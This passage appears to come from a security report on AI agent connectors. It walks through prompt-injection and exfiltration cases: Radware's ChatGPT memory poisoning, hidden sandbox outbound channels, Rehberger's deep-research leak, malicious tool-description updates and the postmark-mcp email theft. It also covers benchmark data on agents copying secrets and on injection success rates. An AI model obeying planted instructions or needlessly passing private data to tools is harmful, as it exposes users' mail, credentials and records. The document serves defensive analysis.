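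Another version of the attack used ChatGPT's Memory, a feature that stores information about the user between conversations. OpenAI had tried to keep Memory and connectors apart by blocking Memory in a chat once ChatGPT had used a connector there. But ChatGPT could still read its memories first and use a connector afterwards.

To exploit this, Radware put instructions in a file and had the user share it with ChatGPT. The file added two rules to Memory. Under the first, ChatGPT had to read the attacker's email with a certain subject line and carry out its instructions every time the user sent a message. Under the second, it had to save anything sensitive the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT followed the attacker's instructions before answering each question, even in a new chat.

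This is a problem for Meta's advice about new sessions, because a chat that begins by loading a poisoned memory does not have a fresh context. Disconnecting Gmail would have cut ChatGPT off from the attacker's email, which contained the instructions to send data out. But the rule about saving sensitive information would have stayed in memory, so ChatGPT could have kept storing information for the attacker to collect if the user later reconnected Gmail. The user would therefore also have needed to check what ChatGPT had stored.

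Radware also changed the medical history stored in a user's ChatGPT memory so that ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice, which caused harm without sending any data out. In another variation, ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox and sent them to the attacker's server, which emailed the same hidden instructions to each address.

Radware reported the vulnerability on 26 September 2025, and three days later sent an improved version of the attack that it said worked every time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December. ChatGPT now opens a link from an email automatically only if the link is in a public index or the user supplied it in the chat. According to OpenAI's January post on link safety, the index comes from a crawler with no access to users' conversations, so an address in it is unlikely to contain a user's private data. For any other address, ChatGPT looks for an alternative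 or shows the user a warning.

The fix blocks the outbound channel but leaves the hidden instruction in the inbox, as most of the fixes on Willison's list did. It is also better suited to ordinary leaks, which put private data in the address itself. Radware's attack encoded the secret in the order in which ChatGPT opened the addresses, none of which contained private data. The safeguard therefore works against this attack only as long as the attacker's addresses stay out of the index. OpenAI describes it as one layer of defence and does not promise that the pages an agent opens are free of harmful instructions.

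### Outbound channels that nobody had listed

Ruth can remove an outbound channel only if she knows about it. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one that did not appear in any list of tools. ChatGPT can run code in an isolated environment, and the researchers found a hidden path from that environment to the public internet. With a single malicious prompt, an attacker could use this path to send out a user's messages and uploaded files. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI closed the path on 20 February, and there is no evidence that anyone exploited it.

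In September, Check Point Research described another leak. The code environments of different ChatGPT accounts could not contact one another directly, but they all installed software through the same internal service. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains that each environment could attach notes to items in that service and read notes left by the others. An attacker could leave a command in a note from one account and collect the answer after the victim's ChatGPT had carried it out.

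The attack worked only if the victim first brought the attacker's instruction into ChatGPT. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: pasting a malicious prompt, opening a shared conversation, or using a custom version of ChatGPT with the instruction in its settings. After that, one ordinary message from the victim was enough to trigger the leak. In the demonstration, ChatGPT answered the user's question and also sent email from the connected Gmail account to the attacker. OpenAI has since shut down the internal service involved.

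Switching off every tool for sending data would not have closed this channel. The data the attacker could take depended on which services the victim had connected. Disconnecting a private source is therefore a more reliable precaution than blocking outbound channels, because it works even when an outbound channel has gone unnoticed.

A search tool can also leak data. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on his blog Embrace The Red, examines ChatGPT's deep research mode, in which the agent may work unsupervised for ten minutes or more. At the time, OpenAI accepted a custom connector for this mode only if it had exactly two tools, named search and fetch. This stopped the agent from changing or deleting data through the connector, but its search queries still went to whoever ran the server, and a query can contain private data.

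Rehberger built a custom server that recorded the queries it received, and connected it to ChatGPT alongside Linear, a service for tracking software projects. He asked ChatGPT for a list of open issues. To make a leak more likely, he also planted instructions in the Linear tickets and in his server's tool description. ChatGPT sent his server sensitive information from the tickets, and in one query it combined the name of a service with credentials from several tickets. A ticket left over from a test of a different agent also led ChatGPT to start looking for a way to post a message in Slack.

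According to Rehberger, all the connected tools share one trust boundary, so the agent can use anything it learns from one connector in a request to another. He advises against enabling a sensitive source, such as a mailbox, in the same research task as a server of uncertain origin.

The planted instructions only made the leak more likely. According to OpenAI's documentation, which Rehberger quotes, ChatGPT can use information from connectors to inform its web searches. Users also ask agents to move data between services as part of their tasks.

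### Leaks without an attacker

When Ruth's assistant checked the weather for lunch, it took "Leeds" from her calendar and sent it to the weather company, which needed the place to give a forecast. If the assistant had also sent Tom's name and the time of the meeting, the forecast would have been the same and Ruth would probably never have noticed. The weather company would have received information it didn't need and hadn't tried to get.

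*ToolMinimize* (2026) models an operator that receives such extras, runs the tool correctly and attacks nobody, but keeps the data it receives for profiling or resale. An operator that sees several calls from the same session can combine them into a fuller picture of the user. Disconnecting the tool afterwards stops further calls but does not retrieve what the agent has already sent.

In tests with invented data and mock services, *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) shows that an agent can choose the right tools and finish the job while passing private facts to tools that don't need them. As with the covert logging attacks, a correct result doesn't reveal the leak, so a check for leaks has to cover the inputs to every call.

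An agent can also reveal something that none of its sources contained. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) gives agents harmless tasks with six ordinary tools, whose results reveal a chosen sensitive fact only when combined. For example, Ruth's calendar might show an appointment every Thursday at a certain address, her bank a monthly payment to a pharmacy, and her files a leaflet about side effects. An assistant that reads all three could work out that she is ill and mention it in a message to a colleague.

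### What MCPHunt measured

The most detailed measurements of accidental transfers come from Li, Sun and colleagues' *MCPHunt* (2026). They gave five models 147 office and programming tasks, none involving an attacker, and eight servers covering files, a database, a web browser, a command line and other common tools. The models ran the tasks in several versions of the same workspace, producing 3,615 recorded runs.

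To detect transfers, the researchers planted marker strings in configuration files, database tables and other places where an agent might find them. The strings looked like real passwords and access keys, but each was unique and unlocked nothing. If a string from one place turned up in something the agent wrote elsewhere, the agent must have copied it there. A program could check for this by matching text, without having to judge what the agent meant.

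Some tasks can't be done without copying a secret. The instruction "Copy everything to project_beta/" covers the passwords, so an agent that left them out would be disobeying. A handover document, however, can be useful without the passwords. Li, Sun and colleagues classed a transfer as required only if the task called for verbatim copying, the secrets were inseparable from the requested content, and an agent that replaced them with placeholders would fail. They fixed the classification before running any model. Two outsiders later classified the tasks independently and agreed with each other on 138 of the 147.

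GPT-5.4 copied a secret in 81% of runs where the task required it and in 13.5% of runs where it did not. The table shows the second, avoidable rate for each model, along with its task completion rate across all runs in the workspaces with planted secrets.

| Model | Avoidable transfers | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
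| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

MiniMax-M2.7 completed the most tasks but also copied the most secrets unnecessarily, so a user who chose a model by task completion would have picked the one that leaked the most.

The route the data took mattered even more than the model. Every model did badly with web pages. GPT-5.4 made an avoidable transfer in 66.7% of runs when it moved information from a web page into local files or a database, compared with 15.2% from a database into a report or other file and zero from one set of files to another.

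In one run, GPT-5.4 had to update a database to match a team directory on an internal website. The page listed access keys next to people's names, and the agent copied two of the keys into the database. Another task asked for a status report based on a project dashboard, and in all three runs the report included the administrator's email address. Li, Sun and colleagues suggest that web pages are harder to handle because they mix secrets with ordinary content. An agent that queries a database can ask for names and leave out the column of keys, but it receives a web page whole and has to separate the secrets from the rest of the text.

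These figures measure copying between tools, which is not yet a leak to an outsider. Most of the secrets ended up in a local file or database, so whether anyone else could read them would depend on who has access to it or what the agent does with it later. The tests did not include email or cloud storage, where a copied secret could leave immediately. However, the rates understate how much sensitive information moved, because text matching misses secrets that the agent paraphrases or encodes.

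Connecting tools per task would do little to prevent most of these transfers. An agent that writes a report from a web page needs to read the page and write the file, so both tools have to stay connected. Connecting fewer tools can prevent only accidental transfers to services that the task doesn't use.

Instructions in the prompt helped some models a lot. GPT-5.4's avoidable transfers fell from 13.9% without instructions to 8.1% with a general reminder about privacy, 1.4% with specific rules for removing passwords and keys, and 0.3% with a detailed explanation of the risk and examples of safe output. It completed about as many tasks as before. So it could leave the secrets out, but often didn't unless instructed.

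The other two models in this test improved less. The most detailed instructions cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's combined rate of required and avoidable transfers from 47.2% to 12.0%, and MiniMax-M2.7's from 50.9% to 26.9%. The general reminder made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A sentence such as "be careful with private information" is therefore a weak safeguard, and even detailed rules work only when the model follows them.

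A data-flow guard doesn't depend on the model in this way. It is a program that tracks sensitive values and removes them when the agent tries to write them somewhere else. The first version of *MCPHunt* reported that a simulated guard eliminated unsafe writes for four of the five models. Li, Sun and colleagues withdrew that result in October 2026, after finding nothing in their records that reproduced it.

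A small live test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 39 pairs of runs on the web page route, the worst of the nine routes studied. The guard reduced the share of runs with an unsafe write from 79.5% to 51.3%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as without it. In a larger comparison across all the routes, the share fell from 40.1% to 4.7%, but the two sets of runs were three months apart and most of the prompts had changed in between, so the guard may not account for the whole drop. The remaining unsafe writes in that comparison were all on the web page route, where some secrets arrived through a web-fetching tool that the guard didn't track.

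## How the risk grows with the number of connectors

Most of the attacks described so far needed only two or three connectors. An agent with twenty gives attackers more ways to get in and more to take once they do. These two effects multiply, so the expected damage can grow faster than the number of connectors.

### A calculation with ten connectors

Suppose that in a given year an attacker compromises each connector with the same probability p, independently of the others. One connector remains uncompromised with probability 1 − p, and all n connectors do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An attacker therefore compromises at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

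If p is 2%, an invented value, the chance that at least one connector is compromised in a year is 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6% with five connectors, 18.3% with ten and 33.2% with twenty. Multiplying p by the number of connectors would give 10%, 20% and 40%, which is too high because it counts a year more than once when the attacker compromises more than one connector.

The damage depends on what a compromised connector can reach. Suppose an agent has ten connectors, each holding data worth v to its owner and each with a 2% chance of being compromised. If the connectors are isolated, a compromise exposes only that connector's own data, so each connector adds an expected loss of 0.02v, for a total of 0.2v.

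Now suppose one agent has all ten connectors enabled, and a single compromise exposes everything. The owner loses 10v in any year when at least one connector is compromised, so the expected annual loss is 0.183 × 10v, or about 1.83v.

Between these extremes, the owner might enable the connectors only in five fixed pairs. An attacker gets into a given pair with probability 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, and the owner then loses 2v. The expected loss over five pairs is 5 × 0.0396 × 2v, or about 0.40v.

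| Arrangement of ten connectors | Chance of at least one compromise | Data one compromise exposes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 18.3% | v | 0.20v |
| Five fixed pairs | 18.3% | 2v | 0.40v |
| All enabled together | 18.3% | 10v | 1.83v |

The chance of a compromise is the same in all three rows, but splitting connectors into groups limits what an attacker gets. For groups of size g, the expected loss is nv × (1 − (1 − p)ᵍ), which is close to n × g × p × v when p is small. With all connectors enabled together, g equals n, and the loss grows with roughly the square of the number of connectors. Removing five of the ten connectors therefore cuts the expected loss by about three quarters, from 1.83v to 0.48v.

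Adding an eleventh connector to the ten raises the expected loss from 1.83v to 2.19v. In isolation, it would have added only 0.02v. About 0.20v of the 0.36v increase is the expected loss of the new connector's data, which is exposed through any of the eleven connectors. The other 0.16v comes from the higher risk to the original ten connectors' data.

A connector with no private data still adds that 0.16v. Disconnecting Ruth's weather service didn't change the route count, because its text was assumed to be safe. If there is a 2% chance that it isn't, the service puts her bank records at risk. The weakest-link property implies this too, but it takes each server's security as given, while the calculation shows how the chance of including a compromised server grows with the length of the list.

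### Where the assumptions fail

Connectors don't fail independently. Two servers may rely on the same code library, and an attacker who corrupts the library gets both. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists this among the four main ways that malicious servers reach users. In the extreme case, all ten connectors share one library and only fail together, with a probability of 2%. The chance of any compromise drops from 18.3% to 2%, but the expected loss is 0.2v in every arrangement, because splitting the connectors into pairs can't contain a failure that affects all of them at once. Separating connectors therefore helps less when they share more weaknesses.

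Connectors also don't all have the same p. Maloyan and Namiot surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers, and 73% told users to run code straight from a GitHub address without checking its integrity. A server installed this way probably has a higher p than one run by a bank. If one connector has a p of 10% and nine have 1%, the chance of at least one compromise is 17.8%. Removing the risky connector lowers that chance to 8.6%, while removing one of the others lowers it only to 17.0%.

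Anyone can send Ruth an email, so her email connector's p over a year might be close to 100%, even if her provider's security is excellent. Her other accounts then depend on the chance that the agent ignores the attacker's text.

The calculation leaves that chance out because it treats any single compromise as exposing everything. Let q be the probability that a compromised connector gets the agent to reveal the data of any particular other connector. With ten connectors enabled together, a connector's data stays safe if that connector isn't compromised, which has probability 1 − p, and if none of the other nine is compromised and gets the agent to reveal the data. For each of the nine, the probability that this doesn't happen is 1 − pq. The expected loss is then 10v × (1 − (1 − p)(1 − pq)⁹).

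| Chance q of reaching another connector's data | Expected loss, all ten enabled |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.83v |
| 50% | 1.05v |
| 10% | 0.37v |
| 1% | 0.22v |
| 0% | 0.20v |

By this estimate, an agent that resists nine out of ten attempts reduces the loss about as much as splitting the connectors into pairs. Doing both reduces the loss to 0.22v, close to the loss under complete isolation.

The pairs in the calculation don't overlap, but people use some connectors for nearly everything. Suppose email is enabled alongside each of the other nine connectors in turn. A compromise of any of the ten can then expose the mailbox, so the expected loss from the mailbox is 0.18v. Each of the other nine can be exposed by a compromise of either itself or email, which adds 9 × 0.0396v, or 0.36v. The total expected loss is 0.54v, compared with 0.40v with separate pairs, and a third of it comes from the mailbox.

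The figure for pairs assumes that nothing carries over from one task to the next. Radware's attack on ChatGPT's memory broke this assumption, because the planted instructions were still there in new chats. If an attacker's text can carry over from each pair to all the others, the expected loss goes back up to 1.83v, and the owner gains nothing by enabling two connectors at a time.

### One hostile server among several

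So far we have assumed that q doesn't depend on the number of connectors. Maloyan and Namiot's experiment suggests that an attack is also more likely to succeed when the agent has more servers.

The researchers used MCP servers for files, code repositories, databases and the messaging service Slack, plus a hostile server of their own. They adapted 710 attack scenarios from two test collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and wrote another 137 that target features of the protocol. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. In one part of the study, the researchers varied the number of connected servers while the attacker always controlled one.

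| Servers connected | Attack success rate | Spread to other servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | not applicable |
| 2 | 58.4% | 34.2% |
| 3 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 78.3% | 72.4% |

The last column gives the rate at which the attack also compromised another server's operations. Maloyan and Namiot don't state whether this rate is a share of all attacks or only of the successful ones.

Every run included one hostile server, so these figures leave out the chance that some server is hostile, which grows with the number of servers and adds to the risk. In the calculation above, ten connectors are more dangerous than five because there is more to compromise and more to lose. These figures show a third effect, which is that a single compromise succeeds more often when the agent has more servers.

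The success rate rises as if each added server gave the attacker another chance, of about 20%, to succeed. With one server, 52.2% of attacks failed. If a fifth of the remaining failures became successes with each added server, the success rates would be 58.2% for two servers, 66.6% for three and 78.6% for five, all within half a point of the measured values. The same pattern would give 93% for ten servers, but Maloyan and Namiot tested no more than five and caution that systems with dozens of servers may behave differently.

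The fit may also be luck, because the table has only four rows and no error ranges. Maloyan and Namiot don't report which legitimate servers they connected in the smaller configurations, which matters because Slack gives an attacker an outbound channel and a database may not. The single-server figure also exactly matches the success rate for one type of attack in another of their tables. If they took it from there, the first row doesn't belong to the same series as the rest.

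For their other main result, Maloyan and Namiot compared MCP with direct function calls, in which the developer connects tools to the model without the protocol. They kept the tools' functions, the hidden instructions and the network delays the same in both conditions.

| Type of attack | Direct function calls | MCP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a document or other resource | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 points |
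| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 points |
| Spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 points |
| All attacks | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 points |

The overall MCP figure also includes a fourth type of attack, which has no counterpart in direct function calls. It exploits sampling, a feature that lets a server request text generated by the host's model, and it succeeded 67.2% of the time.

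According to the abstract, MCP raises attack success "by 23-41%". That range matches neither the absolute differences in the table, which start at 16.6 percentage points, nor the relative increases, which start at 53%. Elsewhere the paper gives a rise of 7 to 15 percentage points for scenarios from existing benchmarks. All of these figures show an increase, but they disagree too much to support a precise estimate.

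It is also unclear why MCP makes so much difference. Maloyan and Namiot blame its lack of boundaries between servers, and in their tests attacks succeeded far less often when they restricted data flow from one server to another. But direct function calls also normally return their results to a single context. Giving up MCP would not remove the problem, because attacks that spread between tools still succeeded about a fifth of the time without it.

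The three language models date from 2024, and newer ones resist injected instructions much better. The upward trend may well persist with a newer model, but 78.3% is a poor estimate of the rate for an agent someone would use today.

### How well current models resist

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, includes results from a benchmark run by the AI safety company Gray Swan. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. The attacks come from public competitions to break AI agents, such as the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of attempts.

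| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1's worst result was 4.1%, when it operated a computer through its screen. Its rate was 0.0% in the tool-use scenarios, which are closest to an agent with connectors.

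According to OpenAI's figures, GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, in which the instruction arrives in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Connectors let in the indirect kind, which succeeded 2.87% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same gap in OpenAI's results for the earlier GPT-5.6.

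Google's model card for Gemini 3 claimed improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute success rates, as VentureBeat noted. Gray Swan, an outside tester, began publishing results this month for many companies' models, including Gemini 4, in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two versions of Gemini 4, Argon and Carbon, did best on prompt injection, with attack success rates of 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks. Anthropic's models were close behind, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL came last at 94.3%.

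The security company PromptArmor found higher rates for several leading models in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which adds attacks based on real incidents to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The table below uses some of the five-attempt results in the formula for ten connectors enabled together. They are a rough substitute, because the benchmark doesn't measure how often one connector reaches another's data.

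| Model | Attack success rate | Expected loss if q equals that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% (± 2.2) | 0.24v |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% (± 3.8) | 0.33v |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% (± 4.2) | 0.37v |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% (± 5.1) | 0.46v |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% (± 6.7) | 0.77v |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% (± 4.0) | 1.70v |

With the most resistant model, the expected loss from enabling all ten connectors together is not far above the 0.20v of complete isolation. With Grok 4.5, it is almost as high as if the agent obeyed every instruction it read. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that attacks work, and the ranges it reports are too wide to distinguish GPT-6 Astra from Claude Fable 5.2.

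### What repeated attempts do

A low success rate per attempt protects Ruth less if the attacker can keep trying. The formula is the same as for connectors. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability a, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

Real attack attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for a model from November 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded in 33.6% of cases after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, whereas independent attempts would have given about 38% and 99%. A likely reason for the lower rates is that some situations are much harder to exploit than others, so an attacker who has failed ninety times is probably facing one of the hard ones.

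More connectors can give an attacker more ways to attempt an attack. If Ruth's assistant reads shared documents and calendar invitations as well as email, an attacker can try putting instructions in all three. Adding connectors can therefore raise q as well as the chance of a compromise, which might explain part of the trend that Maloyan and Namiot found.

Published attack success rates also depend on how new the attacks are. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the reported benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8%. OpenAI trained a model to invent stronger attacks because its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, according to its *GPT-Red*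 (2026).

Anthropic also warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security. Its card includes tests with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. Gray Swan trained the newest version on the same 40 coding scenarios as the test and gave it 200 attempts at each. Against Fable 5.1, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. Probes, an extra safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them, cut the success rate per attempt to 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios.

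In the formula, the probes cut the expected loss from 1.16v to 0.42v against a single attempt, but only from 1.75v to 1.68v against an attacker with 200 attempts.

Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions. Real attackers usually can't practise on the exact system they target, and each failed attempt makes them more likely to be noticed. The test covered coding rather than office connectors. In a browser test using attacks developed against an older model, 29 attempts on Fable 5.1 without safeguards succeeded, across 10 of 110 scenarios. None succeeded with Anthropic's strongest protection, which combines the probes with a check on the agent's actions.

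All the successful attacks in the harsher coding test were against Claude Opus 4.8, an older model to which Anthropic's system passes requests that trigger a filter for dangerous cybersecurity content. The system passed on about 64% of the requests in the test. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The right q for a user's agent may therefore be that of the older model, even though the user didn't choose it.

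## How a connector changes after it has been approved

The calculation with ten connectors used a 2% chance of compromise per connector per year, and a connector can change a great deal in a year. When Ruth connected her file storage in January, she approved the tools it had then. The company behind it can add tools, rewrite their descriptions or replace the program that runs them, usually without asking her again. A standing connection is exposed to all of these changes, and while it is enabled, the agent can also keep reading content from outsiders through it.

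### Six weeks of changes

PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* is the best measurement of how often connectors change after approval. The company tracked 2,517 connectors already live in the two products from mid-May to the end of June 2026, and 931 of them (37%) changed their capabilities, permissions or other properties.

| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
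| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding general instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New OAuth scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for creating, editing or deleting content | 21 |

The Dropbox connector changed in several of these ways at once. It started with eight tools, three of which could write. Six weeks later it had 24, of which ten could write and four were labeled destructive. It also went from no permission scopes to eight and began adding its own instructions to the context. Someone who connected Dropbox in May to let an assistant find documents may not have known by July how much more the connector could do.

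PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, and its headline makes the changes sound more frequent than they were for any one user. One change every nine minutes across 2,517 connectors averages out to about one change per connector every 16 days. The connector for Datadog, a software monitoring service, accounted for 310 of the changes, and 63% of connectors didn't change. The 283 connectors with new instructions got them partly because OpenAI had just added a field for such instructions to ChatGPT.

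Most of the changes look like ordinary product updates. Slack's connector, for example, gained tools for creating channels and editing messages, which customers probably wanted. PromptArmor doesn't identify any of the changes as an attack.

An ordinary update can still undo a user's precautions. Ruth's agent had read-only access to her email and files, so it had no outbound channels and there were no routes for a leak. During the study, Google Drive's connector gained tools for sharing files. If the connector for Ruth's file storage did the same, there would be 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 routes, even though she hadn't changed any settings.

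Whether the new tool would work depends on why her access was read-only. If she had granted a read-only scope, the storage service would refuse to share a file until she approved a wider scope. If the grant already covered sharing and the connector had no tool for it, the new tool could work immediately. PromptArmor's figures are about what connectors offered, so they don't show how many existing users' agents gained new abilities.

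New instructions can matter even when no tool changes. The connector for a product called Aleph included an instruction for agents to call a feedback tool whenever another tool gave wrong or incomplete results. Its makers presumably wanted to improve the product, but PromptArmor points out that the feedback could include sensitive data the user was working with. Hu and colleagues' logging attack used much the same request.

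### Who checks a change

Anthropic leaves most changes to a listed connector to its developer, who can add, change or remove tools by deploying the change to their own server, without a new submission. An earlier version of Anthropic's guidance, *Manage your listing after publishing*, also said that there was no scheduled re-review and that Claude would pick up the new tools the next time it connected. Anthropic has tested the tools of connectors labelled "Verified", but it warns that the label is not a security audit and that the tools can change after the review.

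OpenAI used to be stricter about changes to descriptions. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, a developer, jbrodriguez, asked why a small edit to a tool description hadn't appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT used a reviewed snapshot, so the developer had to submit a new version. If that rule applied throughout PromptArmor's study, OpenAI had reviewed and approved many of the changes the study counted in ChatGPT, but the organisations that had approved the connectors earlier had not.

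Under OpenAI's current *Remote MCP server review requirements*, the company periodically fetches each server's tool definitions and compares them with the published ones. A new or changed definition reaches users once it passes automated checks, and until then they keep the old one. For some apps, workplace administrators can also choose to allow all new actions, only those that read data, or none, according to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*.

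These checks cover what a tool is supposed to do. The program that carries out the call runs on the developer's server, and OpenAI keeps no copy of it. OpenAI acknowledges that server changes take effect before a scan can discover or approve them. A developer who changes only the code can therefore alter what happens to a user's data without triggering a review of the tool's description.

### When the change is deliberate

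Security researchers call it a rug pull when someone turns a trusted server malicious after users have approved it. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026), a study of where defences belong in the protocol, includes rug pulls among the attacks it classifies.

Microsoft (2026) describes how this could happen in a finance department. An agent helps the team's analysts with invoices, using a list of approved suppliers, an Outlook connector and an outside server that checks bank details. The team's service owner approves the outside server without a separate security review. Later, an update adds hidden instructions to the tool's description but leaves its name and visible summary unchanged. The instructions are to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the agent's next request, supposedly to help detect fraud.

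If the configuration doesn't require new approval for a new description, the instructions take effect at once. When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the server the invoice summary and the bank details, and the server returns a plausible answer.

Microsoft presents this as an attack pattern and doesn't name any victim. In the finance example, the attacker needs only an ordinary update. Microsoft advises companies to review a changed tool description as carefully as a change to the agent's system prompt. This standard is stricter than the one implied by its reply to Shaikh and Montaruli, which relied on such servers being trusted.

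In September 2025, researchers at the security company Koi revealed that postmark-mcp, a package for sending email through the delivery service Postmark, was secretly copying every message to its developer. Koi's monitoring software had flagged a change in version 1.0.16, where the developer had added a single line that put an outside address in the blind copy field, which other recipients can't see.

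According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package to npm, a public library of JavaScript code, on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. OSV published a public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September. The developer deleted the package after Koi made contact, but copies that people had already installed could keep sending their email to the developer.

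Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were affected and that together they were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and treated each of those as an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi calls this a rough guess, and it could be far too high. The Hacker News reports only 1,643 downloads in total. Some of those may have been of the harmless versions, and one organisation can download a package many times.

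The case is also a less clear example of betrayed trust than Koi suggests. Koi stresses that the package worked properly for 15 versions, but by The Hacker News's dates, users had only two days to come to trust those versions. The package was also an impostor from the start, since Postmark had nothing to do with it and had not published its own server on npm before the incident. A user who checked who made the package could have avoided it before version 1.0.16 came out.

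When the agent asked postmark-mcp to send an email, the tool sent it, and code that the model never saw sent the extra copy, so the theft didn't require the model to follow a hidden instruction. A model that resists every injection would bring q in the ten-connector formula down to zero, but it would not have prevented this theft, which falls under p, the chance that the connector itself is compromised. Disconnecting other services would not have helped either, because sending the emails was the malicious tool's normal function.

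### What an expiring token limits

The 30-hour limit on the theft of the Monzo balance is weaker than it looked. Croce and South attribute it to the refresh token, but the forum thread they cite, *Token expiry*, gives this figure for the access token. That token lasts 107,999 seconds, one second short of 30 hours, and one developer in the thread plans to renew it automatically every 29 hours.

Monzo issues refresh tokens only to applications that can store a secret securely. Other applications have to send the user back to sign in again. The 30-hour limit therefore protects the user only if the application can't or doesn't renew the token.

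Most people would never notice Claude renewing a connector's token. Anthropic tells developers that Claude does this up to five minutes before the token expires, or when the server rejects it. Claude also requests a refresh token if the service advertises that option. If the host also restarts its connectors whenever it opens, Ruth can shut down her computer on Friday and have the same connections on Monday without signing in again.

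The refresh token can last much longer than the access token. PayPal's *Token Types* lists a 15-minute access token for outside applications and a ten-year refresh token, so an application could use about 350,000 access tokens in a row after a single sign-in. Refresh tokens from Wise, a money transfer company, usually last three months or more.

A short-lived access token helps against a thief who copies it, but in a cross-tool attack the agent itself attaches a valid token to each call. This attacker is limited by how long the agent can use the connector, which depends on the refresh token and on whether the user switches the connector off.

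According to Anthropic, when a provider moves its server to a new address, existing Claude connections keep using the old address until the user removes the connector and adds it again. PromptArmor counted 50 connectors that changed addresses over six weeks. If a provider neglected its old server after moving, some users would still be sending their data there.

### A month compared with two hours

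Suppose a connector turns malicious during a 30-day month and stays that way for nine days, about as long as the malicious version of postmark-mcp was available before a public malware record was published. One user keeps the connector enabled all month. Another enables it once, for two hours at a random time. The table compares the two users and also covers a connector that is malicious all month.

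| Connector is malicious for | Connector is enabled for | Chance that the two overlap | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine days | All month | 100% | 216 hours |
| Nine days | Two hours | about 30% | 0.6 hours |
| All month | All month | 100% | 720 hours |
| All month | Two hours | 100% | 2 hours |

Enabling the connector for only two hours cuts the average exposure time by a factor of 360 in both cases. It reduces the chance of encountering the malicious version by much less, and not at all if the connector is malicious throughout. If the connector changes while it is off, the user gets the changed version when they switch it back on.

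The benefit also shrinks as the connector is used more often. If a user enables it for four separate two-hour tasks at random times, the chance that at least one falls in the nine bad days is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. With ten tasks it is 97%. Connecting per task therefore protects Ruth most from a bad version of a connector she rarely needs, such as the bank connection she set up for her taxes. For email, which she uses every day, it mainly reduces the number of hours a bad version is connected.

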